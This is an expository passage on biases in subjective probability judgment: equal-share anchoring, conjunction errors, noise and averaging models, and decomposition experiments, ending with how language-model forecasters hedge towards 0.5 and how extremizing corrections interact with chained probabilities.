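### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories also influences these judgments, whatever the categories contain. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the categories they are given. Answers lean towards 25% each with four categories and 10% each with ten. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject.

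Even the grammar of a question can suggest how many cases to consider. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two cases, yes and no. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The two questions have the same correct answer, but the first group's answers leaned towards 1/2 and the second group's towards 1/7.

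Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe this with a model that mixes the two influences. In simplified form,

judged probability = w · (1/n) + (1 − w) · S

where n is the number of categories the person has in mind, S is the probability the evidence alone would lead them to, and w is the weight they give to equal shares. When w is 0 the categories have no influence, and when w is 1 nothing else does.

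### Making a closure look likely

Suppose a town library has closed unexpectedly for at least a day in 6 of the past 120 months, so 5% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will do so next month. A campaigner who wants money for a new building lists ten things that could close the library: a burst pipe, a power cut, a boiler failure, a roof leak, a fire, a flood, a strike, heavy snow, an outbreak of staff illness and a computer failure. For simplicity, assume that these are the only causes, that they are equally likely and that no two occur together. Each then has a 0.5% chance of closing the library next month.

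A council member knows all this but, like the people in Fox and Clemen's studies, leans slightly towards equal shares, with w = 0.1 in Clemen and Ulu's formula. The table gives the member's estimate of a closure under three procedures.

| Procedure | Estimate with ten causes | Estimate with each cause split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Judge "closure" against "no closure" | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Divide 100% among all the causes and "no closure" on one list | 13.6% | 14.0% |
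| Judge each cause separately against its absence, then add | 54.5% | 104.5% |

In the last row the council member gives each cause (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.005), or about 5.5%. Few people would object to a 5.5% chance of a burst pipe, and many would think it cautious, but it is eleven times too high, and so is the sum of ten such figures. Splitting "power cut" into "power cut from a storm" and "power cut from a fault", and splitting the other causes in the same way, eventually brings the total above 100%. Dividing 100% among the causes on one list limits the excess over the evidence to at most w, but doesn't remove it.

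Adding also counts some closures twice when the causes can happen together. If heavy snow and a power cut each have a 2% chance, but half of all power cuts result from snow, the chance of at least one is 3%. For ten causes that each have a true chance of 5%, the chance of at least one is 40% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 5%, if they always happen together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

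Finding the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracting it from 100%, as with the marbles, avoids totals above 100%. For the council member with ten causes, this gives 43% instead of 54.5%. This arithmetic is better, but it doesn't correct for the original estimates being eleven times too high.

### A multiple-stage fallacy in reverse?

Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up. On this argument, reasoning from a long list of routes is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a sceptic makes an event look unlikely by adding steps.

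A set of alternatives can always be rewritten as a chain in which each one fails to occur. If the council member gives ten independent causes of closure a 5% chance each, the stagewise product for the library staying open is 60%, and overestimating the chance of closure means underestimating the chance that the library stays open. The same applies to arguments that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right.

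The same correction applies here, so each route's probability should be estimated assuming that none of the earlier ones has happened. If the pipes, the boiler and the roof all get through the month, the building is probably in good condition, and the remaining causes become less likely. Suppose the library is equally likely to be well kept, with a 1% chance for each cause, or badly kept, with 9%. Each cause then has a 5% chance on its own, but the chance of at least one is 35%, not 40%. The correction is much smaller than in the five-step example, where dependence changed the answer almost eightfold. A month without a burst pipe is weak evidence of good maintenance, because most badly kept buildings would get through it too. With a list of unlikely routes, errors in the individual probabilities are a larger worry than dependence.

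When people multiply steps, middling probabilities and missing routes both make the estimate too low. But when people add routes, overrating the ones on the list raises the total, while neglecting the others lowers it. The pruned fault trees show how strong the neglect can be. People can overrate all three routes on a list and still get too low a total if the event usually happens in some fourth way.

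There is also better experimental evidence about the errors from adding than about those from multiplying. The probabilities that the physicians in Tel Aviv gave to four outcomes added up to 164%, and they were too high compared with actual patients' outcomes. No comparable measurement exists for products of five or ten conditional probabilities. But one of the physicians' four outcomes was bound to happen, and the excess may be different for a list of unlikely accidents.

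Few people write down a probability for each route and add them up. More often they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to form an overall impression. The experiments on adding don't apply directly to that. The closest evidence comes from the second fault-tree study, where a fuller tree made a breakdown seem more likely, and from the work on untypical examples, where strange additions made an event seem less likely. A list of vivid, typical routes will probably raise the listener's estimate, but a list padded with odd ones may not.

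None of this makes an argument from many routes invalid, since some events are likely because they can happen in many ways. An event is at least as likely as any one route to it, so anyone who accepts a 20% chance for one route can't consistently give the whole event 10%, however much they distrust the rest of the list. To support a higher total, the person making the argument has to justify the probability of each additional route as if it were the only one on the list. A critic who says the total is inflated should be able to name a route whose probability is too high, or two routes whose overlap is counted twice.

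## Which way the error runs for a given procedure and event

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of requirements when they judge it as a whole and underestimate it when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. Both errors can come from a habit of moving every probability part of the way towards one half. The council member who leaned towards equal shares between "closure" and "no closure" had this habit. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that ordinary lapses of memory would have the same effect even on someone who otherwise reasons correctly.

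### Misreading what one remembers

Suppose someone estimates the chance of a cloudy day by recalling past days and counting the cloudy ones. Each time they check a remembered day, there is a small probability d that they get it wrong, taking a cloudy day for a clear one or a clear day for a cloudy one. If p is the true share of cloudy days in memory, they correctly count a fraction 1 − d of those, and they also count a fraction d of the clear days by mistake. Their average estimate is therefore

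(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If a person remembers 100 days, 10 of them cloudy, and d is 0.1, then on average they miss one cloudy day and count nine clear days as cloudy, which gives 18 cloudy days instead of 10. If 90 of the days were cloudy, the average count would be 82. If 50 were, the two kinds of mistake would cancel and the average count would be 50.

With two categories, the equal-shares formula gives the same line if its weight w is 2d, so the arithmetic that follows holds whether the error comes from faulty memory or a pull towards an even split.

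### Six likely steps and three unlikely ones

As an illustration, the table below applies Costello and Watts's formula to chains of steps, which they did not do themselves. It uses d = 0.1 because that gives round numbers. It assumes that the forecaster properly conditions each step on the earlier ones, that errors at different steps are unrelated, and that the same formula applies to the holistic estimate.

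| Chain | True probability | Average estimate of each step | Product of the estimates | Holistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps of 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.86 | 0.405 | 0.688 |
| Six steps of 0.80 | 0.262 | 0.74 | 0.164 | 0.310 |
| Six steps of 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Three steps of 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

In the second row the holistic estimate is too high and the product too low, although the same person made both with the same bad memory. This happens when each step is more likely than not but the whole chain is unlikely. In the first row both are too low, and the product is much further off. In the last row both are too high, the product by a factor of about two and the holistic estimate by a factor of 13.

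Products of step estimates run low when the true probabilities of the steps are above one half and high when they are below it. Holistic estimates run high when the true probability of the whole event is below one half and low when it is above.

When a chain mixes likely and unlikely steps, the product of the estimates can be too high or too low, and one unlikely step can outweigh several likely ones. With d at 0.1, a step with probability 0.1 is estimated at 0.18, which nearly doubles the product. A step with probability 0.9 is estimated at 0.82, which lowers the product by only 9%. About six steps of 0.9 therefore offset one step of 0.1. A chain of those seven steps has a true probability of 0.053 and an estimated product of 0.055.

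Under this formula, the holistic estimate for any chain of two or more steps is higher than the product, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

Adding up routes gives a simpler result. If n routes cannot occur together and have a total probability P, each estimate carries its own d, and the sum is

(1 − 2d)P + nd

This exceeds the holistic estimate of the same event by (n − 1)d, which grows with the length of the list. When the routes cover every possibility, the sum is exactly 1 for two routes and higher for more. This fits the medical students' estimates of survival and death, which added up to 99%, and the physicians' estimates of four outcomes, which added up to far more than 100%. For the library's ten causes, with a true total of 5%, a d of 0.1 gives a sum of 104%.

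### Evidence for the model

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. By the addition rule, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals 0. This expression adds two terms and subtracts two, so under the model the errors cancel on average, even if each of the four estimates is biased.

Costello and Watts asked 83 people about Irish weather, for example how likely a random day was to be cloudy, frosty, "cloudy and frosty" or "cloudy or frosty". Across 12 such pairs, 49% of the answers for "and" broke the conjunction rule, and 51% of those for "or" broke the corresponding rule. Yet the combination averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, with 66 people, it averaged −3.9, and another combination that should also have been zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts report the mean of these two averages, −0.01, which makes the fit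 look closer than it was.

Other combinations should leave one d uncancelled, such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A), which adds two estimates and subtracts one. Four such combinations averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should leave 2d averaged 49 and 53. These results agree closely and imply that d was about 0.25 for these people.

These results concern how people's answers fit together, since nobody compared the answers with records of Irish weather. The estimates for single draws in Nilsson and colleagues' first Basel experiment can be checked against known chances. When the true chances of drawing a solid marble from a box were 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the students' average estimates were 0.83, 0.71, 0.53 and 0.32. A d of 0.15 would produce 0.82, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29. The students weren't asked to multiply, but multiplying six estimates of 0.83 for six draws at a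 true chance of 0.95 would give 0.33, while the true chance of all six marbles being solid is 0.735.

The value of d varies widely between studies. The physicians' total of 164% implies a d of 0.32. Estimates for natural causes of death were 58% as a single category and a total of 73% when split into three parts, which implies a d of about 0.08. So even where the model correctly predicts the direction of the error, a forecaster can't apply a correction from one task to another.

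### Where noise is not enough

The model has trouble explaining why Bar-Hillel's gamblers preferred a 0.48 chance of drawing seven reds in a row to a 0.50 chance on a single draw. With d at 0.1, the average estimate for the seven reds is 0.483, and the estimate for the single draw stays at 0.50. Noise brings the two estimates closer together, so more people would choose wrongly by accident, but a majority should still choose the single draw. Raising d doesn't help, because it moves the estimate for the seven reds towards 0.50 but never above it. Multiplying the noisy estimates for each step doesn't help either, because it gives 0.25 for the seven reds, which makes that bet look much worse than the single draw.

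The same limit appears in numerical estimates. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, reanalysed two experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson, each with 45 participants. People looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes and estimated probabilities such as the chance that a random shape would be a square, or the chance that it would be a red square. The reanalysis gave conjunctions a higher error rate, d, than single events, on the grounds that checking two things about a remembered case offers more chances for a mistake. The best-fitting values of d were 0.05 for single events and 0.09 for conjunctions.

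| True chance of the conjunction | People's average, first experiment | People's average, second experiment | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The first row fits well. In the second, noise alone could not raise the average from 0.4 to 0.51, because even answers that carried no information would average 0.50. People online went past one half in the other direction, giving an average of 42% for drawing a red marble at least once when the chance was 64%. In both cases, something raises the estimate for "and" or lowers the estimate for "or", in addition to any pull towards the middle.

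The Linda problem is another difficulty for Costello and Watts's original model. In that model the average estimate for "A and B" can't exceed the average for A, so random variation can make an individual break the conjunction rule at most half the time, yet 85% of people broke it with Linda. Costello and Watts first answered that such rates come from flaws in the experiment, and that better-controlled studies find rates of about 50% or lower. They later added a higher error rate for conjunctions, which lets the average for "A and B" rise above the average for A when the true probabilities of the two are close and the conjunction is unlikely.

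With that change, a simulation matched the error rates in 29 problems from a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon to within about four percentage points. The simulation had a lot of freedom to fit the data, because Costello and Watts chose the best-fitting probability for each of the 29 conjunctions, though only within the narrow range that the laws of probability allow. It matched how often people made the error better than it matched the size of their estimates. For the ten pairs that joined a likely event to an unlikely one, people's estimates of the conjunction averaged 0.34 and the simulation's averaged 0.25, almost the same as for the unlikely event alone.

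Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because even an impossible event gets an average estimate of d. With d at 0.1, no event's estimates can average below 10%. The forecasters in Istanbul gave 0.14% for a break in relations, and an expert who consistently says 0.1% must have a d of 0.001 or less. With d that small, the pull almost vanishes for all but the rarest events. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) acknowledge that neither their own model nor Costello and Watts's gives consistently extreme answers without extreme settings. They suggest that people sometimes reason their way to such answers without consulting examples. For instance, almost everyone gives a probability of 1 that something is water if it is H₂O.

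Even if this objection is right, the error may run in the same direction and only be smaller. A d of about 0.01 would explain why Fischhoff's more careful participants gave at least 0.01 for spinner sets whose true chance was 0.002. With that d, three steps of 0.2 give a product of 0.0087 and a holistic estimate of 0.018, while the true probability is 0.008. The product is then too high by about 9%, and the holistic estimate by a factor of about two.

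### Averaging the parts

Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people combine probabilities by configural weighting, the weighted average from the Basel experiments. It gives most weight to the less likely part of a conjunction and to the likelier part of a disjunction. Under this rule, estimates of conjunctions are too high at every level, with no crossover at one half. If six steps each have a probability of 0.95, any average of them is 0.95, but the true probability is their product, 0.735.

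Averaging explains the gamblers' choice and the 0.51 for a true 0.4. The bottom row of the shapes experiments tests averaging against the noise model. Averaging can't give less than the probability of the less likely part, which must be at least 0.8 there, while the fitted noise model gives 0.75. People gave 0.80 and 0.78, so the result lies between the two predictions. Disjunctions also provide some evidence. In a study by Fisk that Busemeyer and colleagues report, people gave two unlikely events average probabilities of 0.36 and 0.14, and put "one or the other" at 0.27. Extra noise would move an unlikely disjunction up towards one half, so it can't explain an average below 0.36. Averaging with a weight of 0.8 on the likelier event and 0.2 on the other gives 0.32.

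The noise model's best-known success does not distinguish it from averaging. If the two parts have probabilities L and H, with L the lower, averaging gives 0.8L + 0.2H for "and" and 0.2L + 0.8H for "or". These add up to L + H, so the combination that Costello and Watts tested also comes to zero when people average. They accept this, but point out that the small departures from zero follow a pattern that their extended model predicts and that, as far as they can see, averaging does not. The model predicts a slightly positive value when the two events' probabilities add up to more than 1 and a slightly negative value when they add up to less. The signs matched this prediction in 19 of 24 cases.

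The idea that people average the probabilities of the parts has trouble explaining problems where few people break the conjunction rule. The average is always above the lower part, so people should break the rule at least half the time, even after random variation has hidden some of the violations. In one of Fisk and Pidgeon's problems, which joined two unlikely events, only 6.6% of participants broke it by rating the pair above just one of its parts.

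The two sides also disagree about whether erratic people make more conjunction errors. Costello and Watts estimated d for each person in their second weather experiment and found that people with a higher d broke the conjunction rule more often (a correlation of 0.57). But they calculated d partly from each person's estimates for "A and B" minus their estimates for A, and a positive difference is itself a conjunction error. The Basel experiment found no such correlation. It had only 29 students, but its test was cleaner because it measured randomness separately, by how much people's answers changed when they judged the same pair twice.

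Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, use other experiments to challenge the noise account of the conjunction fallacy. Zhu and colleagues describe one pattern that is awkward for this account. People sometimes judge B less likely than C given A, yet judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". A uniform pull towards one half can't reverse the order of two estimates. Costello and Watts replied that their model can produce the pattern with suitable settings, because it treats conditional probabilities differently from other probabilities.

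A rule that overrates conjunctions can still be reasonable to use. According to Sundh and Denrell's *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, when people know the probabilities of the parts only roughly, the weighted average correlates better with the true joint probability than the product does. Someone who averages may therefore be better at telling which of two plans is likelier to succeed, but still be far too optimistic about both.

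### Hedging from a few examples

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the Bayesian sampler, people don't misread anything. They recall or imagine a few cases and then hedge, because a few cases are weak evidence. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut, and imagines it hitting, has a success rate of 100% but shouldn't conclude that they can't miss. The sampler adds a small number β to the count of successes and the same number to the count of failures, so with S successes in N cases the estimate is

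(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β equal to 1, the single imagined hit gives an estimate of 2/3. On average, the estimates follow the same straight line as in the noise model, with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so eight imagined cases and a β of 1 give a d of 0.1. The table of chains would therefore be the same under either theory, but the theories differ in what would reduce the bias. If people hedge, considering 80 cases instead of eight cuts d to about 0.012. If they misread one memory in ten, recalling 80 memories makes the estimate less variable but leaves the bias unchanged.

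A stagewise product depends on conditional probabilities, which the two models also treat differently. Costello and Watts's original model covered only unconditional probabilities. In their later version, a person judging A given B first picks out the remembered cases of B, misreading some, and then counts how many of those are A. In the sampler, the person imagines only cases where B has happened, so there is no first stage.

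The difference is large when B is rare. Suppose B has a 10% chance, A has a 20% chance overall, and A is certain if B happens. With d at 0.1, half of the cases that the person takes for B are misreadings, and their average estimate of A given B is 0.54, compared with 0.90 for someone who imagines B directly. If people worked in the first way, multiplying their noisy estimates for each step would add a further error, because those estimates would not fully condition on the earlier steps.

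Zhu and colleagues tested this with two pairs of closely linked weather types, one pair rare ("icy" and "frosty") and the other common ("normal" and "typical"). Eight combinations of judgments should equal zero under Costello and Watts's noise model but not under the sampler. Among 59 students, seven of the eight differed from zero, in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of these students, and of 52 out of 84 in another experiment with more loosely linked weather. On individual answers, the sampler did better only if people draw at most about 17 samples. When the fits allowed larger samples, the noise model did as well in the first experiment and better in the second.

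Powell (2023) reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* and found that a mixture of the two accounts fits best. In this mixture, people misread their samples, as Costello and Watts say, but judge conditional probabilities directly, as Zhu and colleagues say. This supports treating each step of a chain like any other event, as the table of chains does. But the result may not extend to long chains, because a question such as "if it is frosty, how likely is it to be icy?" has only one condition, and people have seen many frosty days, while nobody has seen many cases of five unlikely steps succeeding in a row.

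### The direction for each procedure

The direction of the error depends on the true probability, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. If noise were the only problem, this would matter less, because noise pulls estimates towards one half but never past it. A forecaster who saw that most of their step estimates were above 0.5 could infer that the product was too low.

The size of the correction would still be a guess, because it depends on d. A holistic estimate of 0.11 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.013 if d is 0.1 and about 0.067 if d is 0.05. Average estimates of compound events can also cross one half, as they did when a true probability of 0.4 produced an average estimate of 0.51. A forecaster who knows about these errors may also have overcorrected for them, in which case neither rule applies.

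The table gives the direction of error to expect from someone who has made no such adjustment. "Side by side" means the person judges the whole while looking at their own estimates of the parts.

| Procedure | Kind of event | Expected direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | All of several things must happen; unlikely overall | Too high | Strong for marbles, spinners and shapes; indirect for one-off events |
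| Holistic | All of several things must happen; likely overall | Unclear: noise lowers it, averaging raises it | Weak; estimates of 0.78 and 0.80 for a true 0.8 |
| Holistic | At least one of several unlikely things; likely overall | Too low | Fair for marbles, but the error disappeared with a prize button |
| Holistic | At least one of several things; unlikely overall | Unclear: noise raises it, forgotten routes lower it | Weak |
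| Product | Steps mostly above one half | Too low, and lower still if the steps help one another and the forecaster fails to condition | Good for the single steps; no direct measurement of the product |
| Product | Steps mostly below one half | Too high, unless failure to condition or missing routes outweigh the pull | Arithmetic only |
| Sum of routes | Several separate routes, each judged alone | Too high, unless the list omits a major route | Good; includes physicians' estimates checked against patients' outcomes |
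| Side by side | All of several things must happen; two parts | Too high, but by less than without the parts in view | Fair; one experiment with 41 students |

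## Whether breaking a question into parts makes the answer more accurate

Holistic estimates of a chain of events tend to be too high, and estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to be too low, but this doesn't show which is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers have to ask people to estimate both the whole and its parts, then compare the two resulting answers with a known one. They first did this with quantities, such as how much tobacco a country grows.

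### Quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. About half answered up to five questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The others estimated parts of each answer, and the researchers calculated the total from those estimates. For the film, the parts were the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used in a year and the share of packs that were colour.

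Each answer's error was the factor by which it was too high or too low. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. The decomposed answers were significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and less accurate in only one, by a trivial margin. On the question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

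Breaking a question into parts helped most when people knew very little about the subject. When one group estimated the number of American families, its median error was a factor of 1.3 with either method. When the same group estimated the number of postcards that schools had sent in for a radio contest, its median error was a factor of 831 for direct answers and 148 for decomposed ones, which were still too inaccurate to be useful.

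A later experiment found that splitting a question sometimes made answers less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, randomly assigned 280 people in Oregon to answer questions directly or in parts. The table shows the factor by which the typical answer was too high or too low for seven of the ten questions.

| Quantity | True value | Direct answers | Answers built from parts |
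|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

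Splitting the question improved the answers for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong think that people have little feel for very large numbers, and that splitting a question lets them work with more familiar ones. Splitting worked badly for the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole. Errors in the same direction also compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

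MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all bias the answer in the same direction. The quantities in these experiments often met the first two conditions, because most people know roughly how many Americans there are. Those two conditions may not hold when a forecaster splits an uncertain event into steps. For example, whether a regulator will approve a new drug may be as hard to judge as whether the drug will end up on sale.

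The third condition is a particular problem for chains, because one person's errors often have a common source, such as hedging every step towards one half. If six steps each have a 0.8 chance given the earlier ones, the true answer is 0.26. A forecaster who is too pessimistic by 0.1 at every step gets 0.12, and one who is too optimistic by 0.1 gets 0.53.

Probabilities also leave less room for improvement. A direct estimate of 30% can't be more than about three times too low, whereas direct answers about car accidents were off by a factor of 93. Very small probabilities are the exception. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. A direct estimate of such a chance may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so splitting the question could help a great deal if people know the parts better.

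### Probabilities

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, compared holistic and decomposed forecasts of real events. Their 36 participants estimated the probabilities of compound events directly, and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities needed to compute them. The computed forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones. They also had no better resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

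People forecast compound events holistically about as well as simple ones, which the researchers had not expected. This fits poorly with the marble experiments, possibly because real events often depend on each other, which makes averaging the parts' probabilities a less serious mistake. Wright and colleagues concluded that untrained forecasters may do as well by judging a complex event as a whole as by breaking it into parts. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method.

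An experiment with general-knowledge questions had the opposite result. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 questions both directly and by conditioned assessment. In this method, a person picks a related event and judges how likely the event in question is with and without it, as in the example of the energy crisis and the oil embargo.

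In two experiments, the calculated answers were more accurate than the direct ones. They also changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again.

Splitting a question this way is very different from multiplying a chain of steps, although people call both "decomposition". Splitting averages two conditional probabilities, so the answer always lies between them, and a large error in one is diluted by the other. Multiplying gives a lower answer with each uncertain step.

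*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* attributes the gain in accuracy to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme answers. The second benefit depends on people's original answers being too extreme. Moving estimates towards the middle will not help a forecaster who already hedges too much.

#### When splitting reduces random error

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer expressed the random error in a decomposed estimate as a mathematical function of the properties of its parts, and compared it with the error in a direct estimate.

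Suppose that every probability a person states has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that roughly two-thirds of the answers fall within 0.10 of the truth, and that the errors are unrelated. The error in a direct estimate of the probability of an energy crisis then has a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the person instead estimates that an embargo has a probability of 0.2, and that a crisis has a probability of 0.7 with an embargo and 0.1 without one. The error in the estimate calculated from these three answers also has a standard deviation of 0.10, so breaking the question into parts does not make the answer more accurate in this case.

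If the related event instead has a probability of 0.5, and the crisis has a 0.3 chance if that event happens and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, the error falls to about 0.075. The two conditional estimates now count equally, so their errors cancel better, and a mistake about the related event matters less because the two conditional probabilities are closer together. Random error therefore falls most when the related event is about as likely as not and makes little difference to the chance of the crisis. But knowing whether such an event will happen reveals little about the crisis, so a forecaster who splits the question to think about it more carefully would choose a different event.

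In the chain of six steps with a probability of 0.8 each, unrelated errors of 0.10 per step produce an error of about 0.08 in the product, slightly less than the error of the direct estimate. Random error is therefore only a minor reason to avoid multiplying. The serious danger is a bias in the same direction at every step, which repeating the exercise won't remove.

### Averaging the parts instead of multiplying them

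After judging the probabilities of the parts, people still have to combine them, and those who do this in their heads often take something like an average. Psychologist Peter Juslin's *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (2015) restates an argument he made with Nilsson and Winman in 2009. When people know these probabilities only roughly, for example from a few cases, adding them with weights often gives judgments as accurate as multiplying them. That could explain why people never developed a feel for multiplying probabilities.

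Suppose two plans each have two independent requirements. The first plan's requirements have a 0.9 and a 0.4 chance of being met, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.36. The second plan's have a 0.6 and a 0.4 chance, so it succeeds with probability 0.24. A judge who doesn't know these chances has seen each requirement tried twice, and estimates each chance as the share of successes (0, 0.5 or 1).

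If the judge saw one requirement fail both times, multiplying gives 0 regardless of how the other did. The weighted average, with 0.8 on the lower estimate and 0.2 on the higher, gives 0.2 if the other requirement succeeded both times, so it keeps some information that the product loses. The table gives each rule's root mean square error across the two plans, a measure of typical error that counts large errors more heavily.

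| What the judge has seen of each requirement | Typical error when multiplying | Typical error when averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Two tries | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Twenty tries | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Enough to know the exact chance | 0 | 0.17 |

With two tries, multiplying and averaging are about equally accurate. The products vary widely around the right answer, while the averages vary less but are too high, at 0.49 and 0.38 for the two plans. A judge who only has to pick the likelier plan, and tosses a coin when the scores are equal, is right 64% of the time by averaging and 60% by multiplying.

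The advantage disappears as the judge learns more, and averaging can then even rank plans in the wrong order. A plan with known chances of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a weighted average of 0.50, and one with chances of 0.55 and 0.55 gets 0.55, although the first is more likely to succeed.

Averaging also does badly on long chains, because the average doesn't fall as the chain gets longer. When six requirements each have a 0.8 chance and each is tried twice, the typical error is 0.27 for multiplying and 0.55 for a plain average. The argument for averaging therefore works for pairs, but it can't justify a high holistic estimate of an event that needs many independent things to go right.

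The Basel marble experiments showed the same trade-off in people. Nilsson and colleagues found that students whose answers looked like averages ranked the pairs as accurately as those who seemed to multiply, but consistently overestimated how likely the pairs were. The researchers chose the weight of 0.8 partly because computer simulations had found that it ranks pairs best, however noisy the estimates of the parts.

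#### Why people find multiplying hard

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) suggest in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* that people consider one piece of information at a time and adjust a running estimate by a fixed amount for each. This works for adding but not for multiplying, where the right adjustment depends on the running estimate. For example, a second event with a 0.1 chance should lower an estimate of 0.9 by 0.81, but an estimate of 0.5 by only 0.45.

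Experience doesn't necessarily prevent the conjunction fallacy. Juslin describes studies of people who had bet on football at least a couple of times a month for ten years or more. They translated odds into probabilities very accurately, even allowing for the bookmaker's profit. But when the researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the bettors rated the combined bet as more probable than the unlikely result alone and were willing to pay more for it.

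Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and Juslin reports that this helps people combine probabilities. In one experiment, 30 people solved medical problems that required combining the rate of a disease with the result of a test. Even after instruction in the correct method, those working with ordinary probabilities did poorly and still seemed to add the probabilities instead of multiplying them, while those given the same instruction but working with logarithms of odds matched the correct answers. A forecaster with a calculator can multiply without logarithms, but still has the harder task of choosing the probabilities.

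#### Events with no known probability

Khemlani and colleagues also asked about one-off possibilities, such as the music industry accepting a more relaxed copyright law within ten years. In three experiments, people broadly agreed about how likely these were, so their numbers were not arbitrary. But their estimates of "A and B", "A or B" and "A given B" broke the rules of probability in the ways the averaging theory predicted. People also estimated compound events faster if they had already estimated the parts, which suggests that they reused those numbers.

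An estimate for "A and B" can also be too low to be consistent with the estimates for A and B. Khemlani and colleagues give the example of someone who puts snow at 0.7, freezing at 0.7 and both together at 0.3. That leaves 0.4 for snow without freezing and 0.4 for freezing without snow, so the three probabilities add up to 1.1. If two events each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both happen must be at least 0.4. This check is useful for chains of likely steps because it needs no assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

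### Forecasts by language models

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions, so they are easier to score than people. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI came third.

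*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of scored questions about real events. The paper reports that language models also hedge their forecasts towards 0.5, for example giving 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. Even when an outcome is certain, a model will often give it a probability of 0.95 to allow for something unexpected. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this.

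A model that hedged this much at each of six steps would turn a 38% chance into 5%.

Alur and colleagues correct the hedging by extremizing, which means moving each forecast away from 0.5 by a formula fitted to past results. For a compound event, the result depends on whether the forecaster applies the correction before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose a model gives each of five steps a probability of 0.6, and the correction squares the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Correcting each step first raises it to 0.69, and the product is 16%. Multiplying first gives 8%, which the correction lowers to 0.7%. The two results differ by a factor of more than 20.

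A correction fitted to holistic forecasts should be tested separately before it is applied to a product of step probabilities. If the steps are hedged, their product is too low, and extremizing it makes the error worse.

The system also becomes more accurate by repeating the whole estimate instead of splitting the question. Several copies of the model research the question independently, and each gives a probability. Alur and colleagues found that a plain average of these probabilities was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number itself did substantially worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Averaging repeated holistic estimates reduces random error without the assumptions that splitting requires, but it does not remove a bias that all the copies share.

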